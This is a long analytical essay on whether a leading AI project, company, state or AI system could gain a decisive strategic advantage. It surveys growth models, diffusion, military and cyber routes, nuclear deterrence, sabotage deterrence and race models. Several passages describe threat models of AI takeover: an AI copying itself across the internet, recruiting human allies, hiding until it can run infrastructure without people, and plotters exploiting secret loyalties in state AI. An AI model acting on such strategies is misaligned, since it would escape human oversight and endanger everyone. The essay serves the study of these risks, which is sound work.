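Where strong denial failed against self-reinforcing AI, it delayed the 100-fold gap by an average of 1.3 years. It did poorly in large part because Sytsma defined even strong denial as lowering λx by only 0.06. It can therefore end the self-reinforcement only if λx started below 0.06, which is true of about one in eight positive draws. A blockade that cut the leader off from all new chips might reduce λx by much more.

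Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs with self-reinforcing AI partly support this, since strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes when it began early and about half as many when it began at the fivefold gap. Without self-reinforcement, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and at the fivefold gap it prevented three times as many extreme outcomes as weak denial. A follower in that position would gain at least as much from a forceful policy as from a prompt one. It would also need to control something the leader couldn't easily replace, which is hard for a bloc with a fifth of the leader's income unless it has the right companies or allies.

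### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson gives trade a much larger role in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an exploratory essay on whether the leading country could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone.

A leader pulls away when growth keeps accelerating, and Davidson thinks this could happen to whole economies once AI and robots can do all work. Output could then pay for more workers, who would produce more output, and growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. (Davidson notes that most economists expect no great acceleration.) In Davidson's illustration, each economy grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

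dY/dt = kY²

Suppose one economy starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other with 40. When the larger has grown tenfold, from 60 to 600, the smaller has grown from 40 to 100, and the larger has 86 per cent of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 per cent.

Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25 per cent of world output, and if all other countries traded freely with one another, they would behave as one economy three times its size. A country or bloc therefore needs over half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to about 73 per cent. The United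 States and its allies together already produce more than half.

A country with more than half of world output would still depend on foreign suppliers. Nobody can currently make advanced chips without firms in several countries, and Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third. But the leader would still have the larger economy, and if output came to double every year or faster, it could make up the loss quickly. Threatening to stop trading might even get it a trade deal that let it pull ahead without losing this output.

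Davidson finds diffusion the most serious objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades because they could adopt technology that others had developed. American AI companies would also have strong reasons to sell abroad, since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might show German workers how to build better robots in a German factory. Those robots would build the next generation in Germany, where the government could tax the proceeds and competitors could reverse-engineer the machines.

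To stop diffusion, the US government would have to block many sales that would make Americans richer. Davidson therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to prevent diffusion. Such an effort would most likely come from a coalition of the United States and its allies, which would extend its controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to prevent diffusion.

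Members of such a coalition might worry about being left behind next. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a coalition together, and a single country has a government that can stop half its economy from breaking away.

In the comments on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo argued that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If AI made a country's progress a hundred times as fast, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take its products apart and copy them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson replied that followers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as invention, because a copier starts with more clues. They then realised that Kokotajlo had been imagining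 followers without comparable AI. He agreed that copying might speed up almost a hundredfold if Germany, France and Brazil all had their own superintelligent AI.

The remaining disagreement was over how long the leader would be alone and how much it could build in that time. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped to write, Davidson estimated that a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. Davidson accepted that Germany might then be unable to catch up by using Chinese AI, but expected followers to get AI about as good as the leader's once the rapid software gains ran out. If building up industry took many more years, they would have time to recover. Kokotajlo expected software and industry to take off together, giving the leader more than half of the world's useful productive capacity within those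 six months.

Existing companies might also take a large share of the gains. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chips. If the leading AI developer offered it poor terms, ASML could wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligent AI would find a way round this, perhaps by buying ASML, stealing its data or hiring away its suppliers. He also thought most other industries would be harder to organise against the leader because they have no such monopoly.

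A single company would find it much harder to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that a firm with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has $400 trillion. To overtake the world in nine months, the firm would have to double its stock every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that doubling would take about a year soon after AI reaches human level, though a later note to the essay says faster doubling would be more plausible after a burst of rapid software progress. The company would also have to keep its monopoly while governments watched it acquire the means to arm itself.

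Even a country that outgrew the world might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow when it ran out of new technology to discover, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests it could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space while still ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90 per cent of world output that captured 90 per cent of the energy that misses the Earth would keep that share after everyone had the same technology.

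### Adoption and invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts that being first matters so much. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which eventually change most industries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review published with a reply from Ding, summarises the book's thesis as the claim that countries rise by spreading such technologies through their own economies faster than their rivals do. This diffusion within a country can strengthen a leader or a follower, whereas diffusion between countries mostly helps followers.

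Ding studies the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany made the famous breakthroughs in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, yet computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had its productivity boom in the 1990s. Ding argues that the successful countries did better because they trained many ordinary engineers as well as a few outstanding ones.

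Sytsma's equations allow for a result like this, but none of the simulations tests it, because the leader always starts level or ahead in everything. With the "stable gap" values and ample hardware, a country with 22 per cent better technology would eventually fall behind a rival more than about 33 per cent ahead in deployment. The rival would learn more from use than the country gained from its better technology, and would in time lead in both technology and deployment.

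David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks a simpler explanation fits the Japanese case. Japan had a much smaller population than the United States, so it would have needed far higher output per person to match American total output. Ding replied that Japan's challenge was real, since its total output reached 71 per cent of the American figure, while China's is now around 65 per cent. Even so, Kang's point is a reminder that a country needs size, as well as the productivity that wide adoption brings, to outweigh its rivals.

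It is also unclear which country now adopts AI faster. Ding (2024) argued in *China's AI Implementation Gap* that China was weak at putting AI to use, partly because it had been slow to adopt earlier information technology. More recent research described by Harvard portrays a Chinese strategy built around adoption, in which local governments quickly turn central targets into their own orders. Liuzhou's city government, for instance, invested 200 million yuan to bring a robot maker into the local car industry. Such investments show what officials want, but figures on how much work AI does in Chinese firms would be stronger evidence of adoption. Sytsma thinks China might become dominant without the best models because it can deploy technology and build infrastructure on a large scale. If so, American controls that kept China from the frontier would not be enough to prevent this.

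The long delays Ding describes are evidence against a quick decisive advantage. A general-purpose technology usually takes decades to raise productivity across an economy, as firms reorganise and workers learn new skills. If AI follows that pattern, a lead of a few months at the frontier will have disappeared long before it could make one country much richer than another. Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, complains that such delays make the theory of little use to politicians, who rarely plan decades ahead. He also objects that nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose.

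AI might spread faster than earlier technologies because it can help with its own adoption. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed the book, ask whether AI, unlike those technologies, will replace workers so quickly that its own replication drives its adoption. People had to redesign factories and retrain staff to use electricity, but a sufficiently capable AI could plan the new production line itself and then run much of it. That would shorten the delay in adoption and make a short lead more valuable. It would also weaken the advantage that Ding attributes to a large body of trained engineers, since any country able to buy good enough AI could get much of their skill with it.

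## From better AI to control over others

A leader with much better AI still has to make everyone else obey, or at least make them unable to resist, which is step 4 of the argument. In CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn describes several things that have to go right. A country has to develop the AI and put it to use, and the AI has to give it an advantage in a particular contest. The country then needs a plan for turning that advantage into victory while its opponents try to stop it. Lohn expects AI to decide some contests, but thinks bottlenecks and countermeasures will limit how many. Leads in AI may also be too small and brief to decide many of them.

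A single improvement in AI might not give the leader control over a close rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. People who want their country to race seem to assume that whoever reaches a certain level will dominate everyone below it, including a rival just one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader may have to be much further ahead, for instance at level 30 when its rival is at level 15. If AI gains a level every two months, that requires a lead of two and a half years. If it gains a level every week, the required lead is 15 weeks, only slightly longer than the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed the closed ones in December 2026.

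A much weaker rival can also be safe from the leader if attacking it would do the leader too much harm, perhaps because of weapons the rival has owned for decades.

### What each route to control needs

In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, the blogger Pimpale suggests asking who could use each route to domination, what materials it needs, what could counter it and how long the user would control the AI. A rogue employee might have control for only a few hours and the leaders of a coup for a few days, so a plan that required new factories would be useless to them. Pimpale also separates capabilities that work as open threats, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they are secret. Secret capabilities are more likely to end in violence because, for example, an AI company with a hidden swarm of armed drones would have to use it before the government found out.

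The timings below are rough guesses, since nobody has tried any of these routes with AI far better than people.

| Route | Time | Materials | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons | Years to build in quantity, unless robot factories already exist | Factories, energy and raw materials | Hard to keep, because factories and tests are visible |
| Cyberattack | Weeks or months to get into the systems, then hours | Computers | Essential until the attack |
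| Economic weight | Years or decades | A large share of world output | Unnecessary |
| Persuasion | Months or years | Computers and access to an audience | Useful, since people distrust known manipulation |
| Capture of a government | Years while the state adopts AI, then days | Mostly the state's own | Essential until the takeover |

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for the military route in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories to produce millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He also thinks a lead of a few months might be enough, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drone swarms or design new biological weapons. This faster approach needs far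 less material than mass-producing interceptors and drones, but the frontrunner would be relying on a few untested weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. If so, slow progress in robotics could hold back a leader with brilliant designs. A RAND report by Burdette and colleagues (2026), *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, also emphasizes numbers. It recommends that American forces use AI to exploit mass, deception, resilience to cyberattack and the delegation of decisions to junior commanders. Deception also helps a weaker side that has something to conceal.

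A cyberattack does not require factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that suddenly destroys a state's critical infrastructure. It also describes how hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out electrical transformers, which can take years to replace. Such an attack could cripple a country without giving the attacker control of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that few cyberattacks have had a large effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces, though past attacks may be a poor guide to what much better AI could do.

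Persuasion alone looks like a weaker route. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites research by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. But winning an argument is much easier than persuading a government to give up its independence, and officials could ask their own AI for a second opinion. Persuasion would probably be more useful in support of the other routes, for example by recruiting an insider who can open a network or a general who will stand aside.

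A company or faction could also take over the state from within instead of fighting it. Coups have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. Aschenbrenner warns that one political leader could have complete control of a robot army and police force, which would remove the risk of a revolt. Kokotajlo said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs will not need humans. If one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best AIs, he said, about ten minds will decide almost everything.

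The plotters would need few weapons of their own, because they could use the ones the state had already bought. But they would have to wait until the state had handed much of its work to AI, and a secret loyalty built into that AI would be useless to them once an auditor found it. A government that bought AI from several competing companies and kept people in its chain of command would be harder to take over.

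### The Gulf War and the conquistadors

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead and included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive.

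This is good evidence of what happens when armies with such unequal equipment fight. However, the coalition already had its equipment in quantity when the crisis began, and it still spent more than five months moving forces to the region and over five weeks bombing before the ground attack. A country whose AI had only just designed such weapons would first have to build them and train people or machines to use them. The coalition also aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years.

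Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told Rodriguez in November 2025 that superior technology often fails to bring political control. The United States had unquestioned technological dominance over its opponents in Vietnam and the Taliban in Afghanistan, but lost both wars. Robot soldiers might make an occupation easier, since they would not get tired or have families asking for them to come home, but the Gulf War is not evidence that they would.

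The Spanish conquests in America are a better precedent for control, because the conquerors went on to rule. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each set out with a few hundred men and brought down an empire of millions. Their steel, horses and guns gave them an advantage, but not an overwhelming one. In *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo says he thinks they won largely through strategy and diplomacy, in which they had more relevant experience than the rulers they attacked. He concludes that an AI might take over with modestly better technology and planning, even if it began with a tiny share of the world's resources.

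Critics answered that disease was the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox struck the Aztec capital in 1520, the year before it fell. An epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor a few years before Pizarro arrived, and his death set off a civil war. Kokotajlo replied that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90 per cent, a force that seemed to have beaten an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, which would reduce its strength by much more than 90 per cent.

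Kokotajlo's third case avoids this problem. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had carried out a plan to seize key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and without help from epidemics. However, he controlled harbours and sea trade, and left the large inland states in place.

Local allies are a more serious complication. About 98 per cent of Cortés's army were native people, many of whom wanted to be rid of the Aztecs and did not expect the Spanish to become their new rulers. In Grace's reading group, Kokotajlo argued that an AI would find allies in the same way, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them with the AI as its strategic adviser.

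That answer makes the Spanish case more useful, because it shows that conquerors can win without being stronger than everyone else combined, which Christiano's original calculation required them to be. They can use the strength of people who misjudge them. But the Aztecs and Incas had no other power with guns and ocean-going ships to turn to, and little time to learn. Japan had time and warning after American warships arrived in 1853, and it built a modern army and economy without losing its independence. The followers in an AI race would be more like Japan if their AI were only a few months behind the leader's.

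### Why the American nuclear monopoly did not lead to world control

The United States may have had too few atomic bombs to take over the world during its monopoly from 1945 to 1949. It had 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and reached about 170 only in 1949. In May 1949, a military committee led by General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from overrunning much of Western Europe.

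These estimates support the view that Soviet strength made the monopoly less than decisive, but they don't explain why the United States held back over the next few years. By 1953 it had more than a thousand bombs, while the Soviet Union had perhaps a tenth as many and few aircraft that could reach American cities. Pimpale writes that several hawks, some of them senior officers, argued for a preventive war in this period. Eisenhower rejected the idea, saying there weren't enough bulldozers "to scrape the bodies off the streets".

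Winter-Levy also stresses restraint in explaining why the United States did not launch a nuclear attack during its monopoly. American leaders doubted the public would tolerate a surprise attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like aggressors. The shortage of bombs was probably the main constraint in 1946, with restraint mattering more as the arsenal grew.

After inventing the atomic bomb, the United States took about as long to build a large arsenal as the Soviet Union took to build its first bomb. By contrast, an AI developer with enough chips can copy a finished model in hours. The delay would come afterwards, when the leader tried to turn the model's designs into weapons.

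### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a state has a decisive advantage only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it can accept. Nuclear weapons make this very hard. Winter-Levy observes that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States can't force Russia to give way on matters over which Russia would risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn deterrence as well. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power.

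Nikita Lalwani, Winter-Levy's colleague, described three ways to get past an enemy's deterrent. An attacker could destroy all the weapons before the enemy launched them, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot the missiles down.

Submarines are the hardest targets to destroy. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. Mobile missile launchers are more exposed because AI could search for them in satellite and intercept data, and the United States probably already has more of this data than its analysts can read. The defender could respond with decoys, faster vehicles and netting over roads.

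The attacker has to find nearly everything at once. Suppose the enemy has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹¹⁰, or about one in three. At 99.9 per cent each, it rises to about nine in ten. In reality the chances would be correlated, because a sensor that worked on one submarine would probably work on similar ones, and a decoy that fooled the attacker once might fool it every time. The attacker could not test the whole plan in advance to find out whether its sensors would work or be fooled.

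Missile defence could intercept some of the surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner cites Iran's attack on Israel with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies intercepted. But one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. If defences stopped 99 per cent of those, two would still get through on average, and few governments would accept losing two cities in order to win.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider cyberattack the most plausible way to stop retaliation, and Amadori and colleagues list it among the mechanisms that supporters of the dominance doctrine propose. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, but the networks that connect them to the weapons may be vulnerable. Here too, the attacker would have to rely on malware it had never tested on the real target.

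How much safety this gives depends on whether defenders adapt as fast as AI improves. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders started in 2020 and plan to finish in 2031. An AI that sped up military research tenfold could produce a century's worth of new ways to find submarines in about the time it takes to build one. Decoys and nets are much quicker to make, but Winter-Levy notes that a rival may not know it needs them if the breakthrough is better analysis of data the leader already collects. A new network of ocean sensors would be easier to notice.

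Rendall and colleagues report a sharp disagreement about what superintelligence could do. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a deterrent in ways that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh think a superintelligence would have powers that people have traditionally ascribed to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a deterrent might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be unsure, but it doesn't show that there is a way to find every submarine. A fast takeoff makes a period of vulnerability more likely, but a leader that attacked would still risk losing its cities if it had misjudged that vulnerability.

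### Coalitions, sabotage and pre-emptive attack

Other states can act against the leader before it attacks. In 2019 Kokotajlo noted that any great power of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted. Coalitions eventually defeated Napoleon and Hitler, but none formed against the United States when it became the only superpower in 1991. States are slow to combine against a leader they do not fear or one that offers them good terms. Nuclear weapons make the size of a coalition less important, since a single well-armed state can resist if its deterrent survives.

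Rivals could also damage the leader's AI project before it produced anything decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would expect rivals to disable its project by covertly sabotaging its training runs, openly launching cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to disrupt. They want states to make the arrangement more stable by telling one another how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting outsiders see some of the work inside.

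Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that states are already in this position. Each would have to believe that a rival took superintelligence seriously, would act to stop it, and would either succeed or start a total war. States have often failed to act against clearer threats. North Korea, for example, bet correctly that nobody would do enough to stop its nuclear programme. Mowshowitz also thinks sabotage might delay a rival by only months, and would become harder as AI took over more of the work and checked it for errors.

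Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also conclude that deterrence could slow AI development for a time but probably not halt it permanently. A missile can destroy a data centre, but algorithms and chips will keep improving elsewhere, and eventually developers may not need huge, conspicuous sites to train frontier models. Better security might defeat spies and hackers before then, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. A state might then bomb a data centre because of a mistaken report about what was happening inside.

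Sabotage that delays the leading company by a few months could still prevent a decisive strategic advantage. If the leader is three months ahead, a three-month delay eliminates its lead. But the saboteur would first have to identify the leader, which is difficult when companies keep their best models unreleased. Delaying one company might also just put another from the same country in front.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. Even so, a state that saw a rival's AI improving explosively might accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the possibility of such a war undermines the case for racing. If superintelligence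 would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, racing to build it makes war between great powers more likely.

A leader might try to avoid such a war by promising not to use its advantage. Patell and Guest explain that rivals would find this hard to believe, because a government planning conquest would make the same promise and then break it, and even a sincere government could change its mind or lose power. To reassure rivals, the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern its AI's behaviour, or change who has authority to use the AI. Patell and Guest do not think current measures would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would be both dominant and hostile. But a rival that was unsure about either might need much less reassurance to decide against war.

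### Companies, states and AI systems

A company is poorly placed to dominate the world by itself. It has no army and works under a government that has one, so Christiano doubts that a company could do what a major power might. A company might also attract foreign attacks without a state's protection. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

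Companies have sometimes conquered states. In 1757 Robert Clive of the East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 soldiers. He won less through military superiority than by arranging for one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, to hold back his troops. The company put Mir Jafar on the throne, and in 1765 it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes. The British state later brought the company under its supervision, and in 1858 took over the company's territories.

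It is therefore hard to believe that an AI company could defeat or outgrow the whole world without governments intervening. It is more plausible that the company could capture its own government, particularly if AIs took over the company first, as Kokotajlo had in mind. The winner would then control one country but would still have to deal with all the others.

States have much better prospects. A government can tax its whole AI industry and spend the money on secret research, so it does not have to sell its discoveries to stay solvent. It also has armed forces ready to use new weapons. A state several years ahead in AI could probably defeat any country that had neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. To control the other nuclear powers, it would need to find a way around their deterrents and act before they adapted or attacked. With a lead of a few months, this is conceivable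 only if the takeoff is very fast.

However, a fast takeoff would also make it harder for the state to control its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody has a decisive strategic advantage through AI they cannot control. Rapid, self-reinforcing progress would widen the state's lead in capabilities but leave less time to check whether each new system was safe. The state would therefore be most likely to lose control of its AI in the same conditions that gave it the best chance of dominating everyone else.

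Step 5, in which the leader uses its advantage, is also less certain for a state than for an AI. Pimpale thinks a usable definition of decisive strategic advantage should include the will to act. A weapon that would kill 99 per cent of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but no democratic government would use it. Patell and Guest warn that a government's intentions might change once it had overwhelming power, so the restraint of the 1940s is only moderate evidence about the future.

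Bostrom's argument that an AI would be more likely than a human group to use its advantage depends partly on attitudes to risk. A participant in Grace's reading group imagined the United States being offered a bet with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed. The United States would probably have declined, but an AI with no aversion to risk and goals that extended across the universe might accept. An AI whose main goal was to continue existing would refuse. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore strongest for AIs with ambitious goals and little aversion to loss.

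Rendall and colleagues count such an AI as one of three dangers of a race, along with being overtaken and starting a war. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or offer to help a government with little to lose. It might not need to be ahead of other AIs if they would cooperate with it. Threats against cities might not deter an AI that did not care about people, although a nuclear war would also destroy the power stations and chip factories it needed. It would have good reason to avoid open conflict until it could run these facilities without human help.

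The claim that an AI system could gain and use a decisive strategic advantage is more plausible than the same claim about a company, and in some ways more plausible than the claim about a state. For this to happen, developers would have to lose control of AI far more capable than today's, and the AIs still under human control would have to be too weak or too few to stop it.

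## Does a likely frontrunner make multipolar outcomes less worth studying?

Suppose the first six steps of the argument are right and a multipolar outcome is improbable. The case for step 7 is then that researchers are scarce and should focus on the most likely future. In that future, one project dominates, and the goals of its AI determine almost everything that happens afterwards, including what becomes of everyone else. Getting those goals right would matter enormously, while studying how several powerful AIs or their owners might live together, for example under a treaty, would be of little use.

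This is a reasonable argument for giving unipolar outcomes more attention. How much more depends partly on how quickly research runs into diminishing returns.

### From probability to effort

People tend to solve the easier problems first, so each extra researcher usually achieves less than the last. If every extra researcher achieved as much as the last, all of them should work on whichever outcome offered the larger expected benefit. With equal stakes, even a 40 per cent chance of a multipolar outcome would then justify no research on it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, under which each doubling of resources produces roughly the same amount of progress. For example, the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady pace even though spending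 on drug research has grown exponentially.

Let *p* be the chance of a multipolar outcome, *M* the number of people studying such outcomes and *U* the number studying unipolar ones. With logarithmic returns and equal stakes, the expected value of all their work is proportional to

p × log M + (1 − p) × log U

An extra researcher adds p/M in the first area and (1 − p)/U in the second. The best split makes these equal, which happens when effort is proportional to probability. A 20 per cent chance of a multipolar outcome therefore earns 20 of every 100 researchers. If only 2 of the 100 study it, the value of an extra researcher there, compared with one elsewhere, is

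(0.2 / 2) / (0.8 / 98) ≈ 12

So a multipolar outcome can be unlikely and still be the best subject for the next researcher to take up.

The answer changes if research can make more difference in one kind of world than in the other. How much difference it can make depends on the stakes and on tractability, meaning how much a given amount of work helps solve the problem. The table shows the product of the two.

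| Chance of a multipolar outcome | Difference research can make there, compared with a unipolar world | Best share of effort | Relative value of an extra researcher if the share is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 50% | 49 |
| 20% | The same | 20% | 12 |
| 20% | Half as much | 11% | 6 |
| 20% | A tenth as much | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| 5% | Twice as much | 9.5% | 5 |
| 5% | The same | 5% | 2.6 |
| 5% | A tenth as much | 0.5% | 0.3 |

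Giving multipolar outcomes 2 per cent of the effort when they have a 20 per cent chance of happening is about right only if research can achieve about a tenth as much there. The difference might be that large, because many governments and companies would have to adopt a proposal for keeping the peace between them, whereas a single project could adopt a better training method by itself. It is also hard to study how very capable AIs will treat one another when none exist yet. But states have long experience of arms control, and researchers can already watch AI agents bargain and compete. Nobody has measured the difference well enough to say which row of the table is closest.

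Logarithmic returns are also only an approximation. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler suggesting that returns in new fields are closer to the square root of the resources, and research on the long-term effects of AI is fairly new. With square-root returns, effort should be proportional to the square of the probability, so an outcome with a 20 per cent chance should get about 6 per cent of the effort. If that outcome gets only 2 per cent, an extra researcher there is worth 1.75 times as much as one elsewhere, compared with 12 times under logarithmic returns. A 2 per cent share would be right for an outcome with a 12.5 per cent chance. Both formulas fail for a problem that needs a large minimum effort, because two researchers might achieve nothing.

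According to Grace, Bostrom himself considered influence as well as probability. He suggested that activists who want the greatest expected impact might plan for situations in which large players such as governments are not paying attention, since a small group has more influence there. Grace added that activists could also try to change whether the large players pay attention. Similarly, research on multipolar outcomes can change how likely those outcomes are. For example, a reliable method for checking that a rival is keeping an agreement would make the agreement more likely, which would in turn make it more likely that several powers survive. The formula leaves out this effect because it treats *p* as fixed.

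It also assumes that research on relations between several parties is worthless if the outcome is unipolar. That would be true only if those relations stopped mattering as soon as one project was likely to win.

### How rivals affect safety before anyone wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in which there is always exactly one winner. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winning team chose safety level *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

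A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s*, winning that way is worth just under s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to compete as long as the leader's safety is no higher than

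Δ / e

The leader therefore chooses this level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*, and it always wins. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity raises its safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 per cent.

Everyone in this example knows from the start which team will win. The frontrunner still has to take risks to stay in front, and how many it takes depends on the second team's ability and attitude. It can ignore its rivals only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. So even someone certain of a unipolar outcome would have good reason to study the losing teams.

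The danger usually grows with the number of teams. When μ and enmity are both 1 and capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. The race is safer when teams know less about capabilities. If no team knows any capabilities, even its own, the chance of disaster with two teams falls to 50 per cent. If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

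These percentages follow from the chosen values and aren't predictions about real AI companies. The model also includes only the drawbacks of taking precautions. If customers avoid unreliable AI, or if safety research makes AI more useful, a leader would have reasons for caution that the model leaves out.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to two states that can either pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumed that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and allowed for a catastrophe being worse than losing to the other state. Closely matched states race unless they consider a catastrophe very costly. When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, while the other races because the pause gives it a chance to overtake. In other cases, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

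A careful frontrunner therefore needs to know how its rival judges the danger. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says companies face the same problem, because a laboratory that pauses alone may fall behind without making the world safer. Roussel and colleagues also find that a pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller. By the same reasoning, convincing governments that the winner will gain a decisive strategic advantage makes them more likely to race.

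### Bargaining with the project in second place

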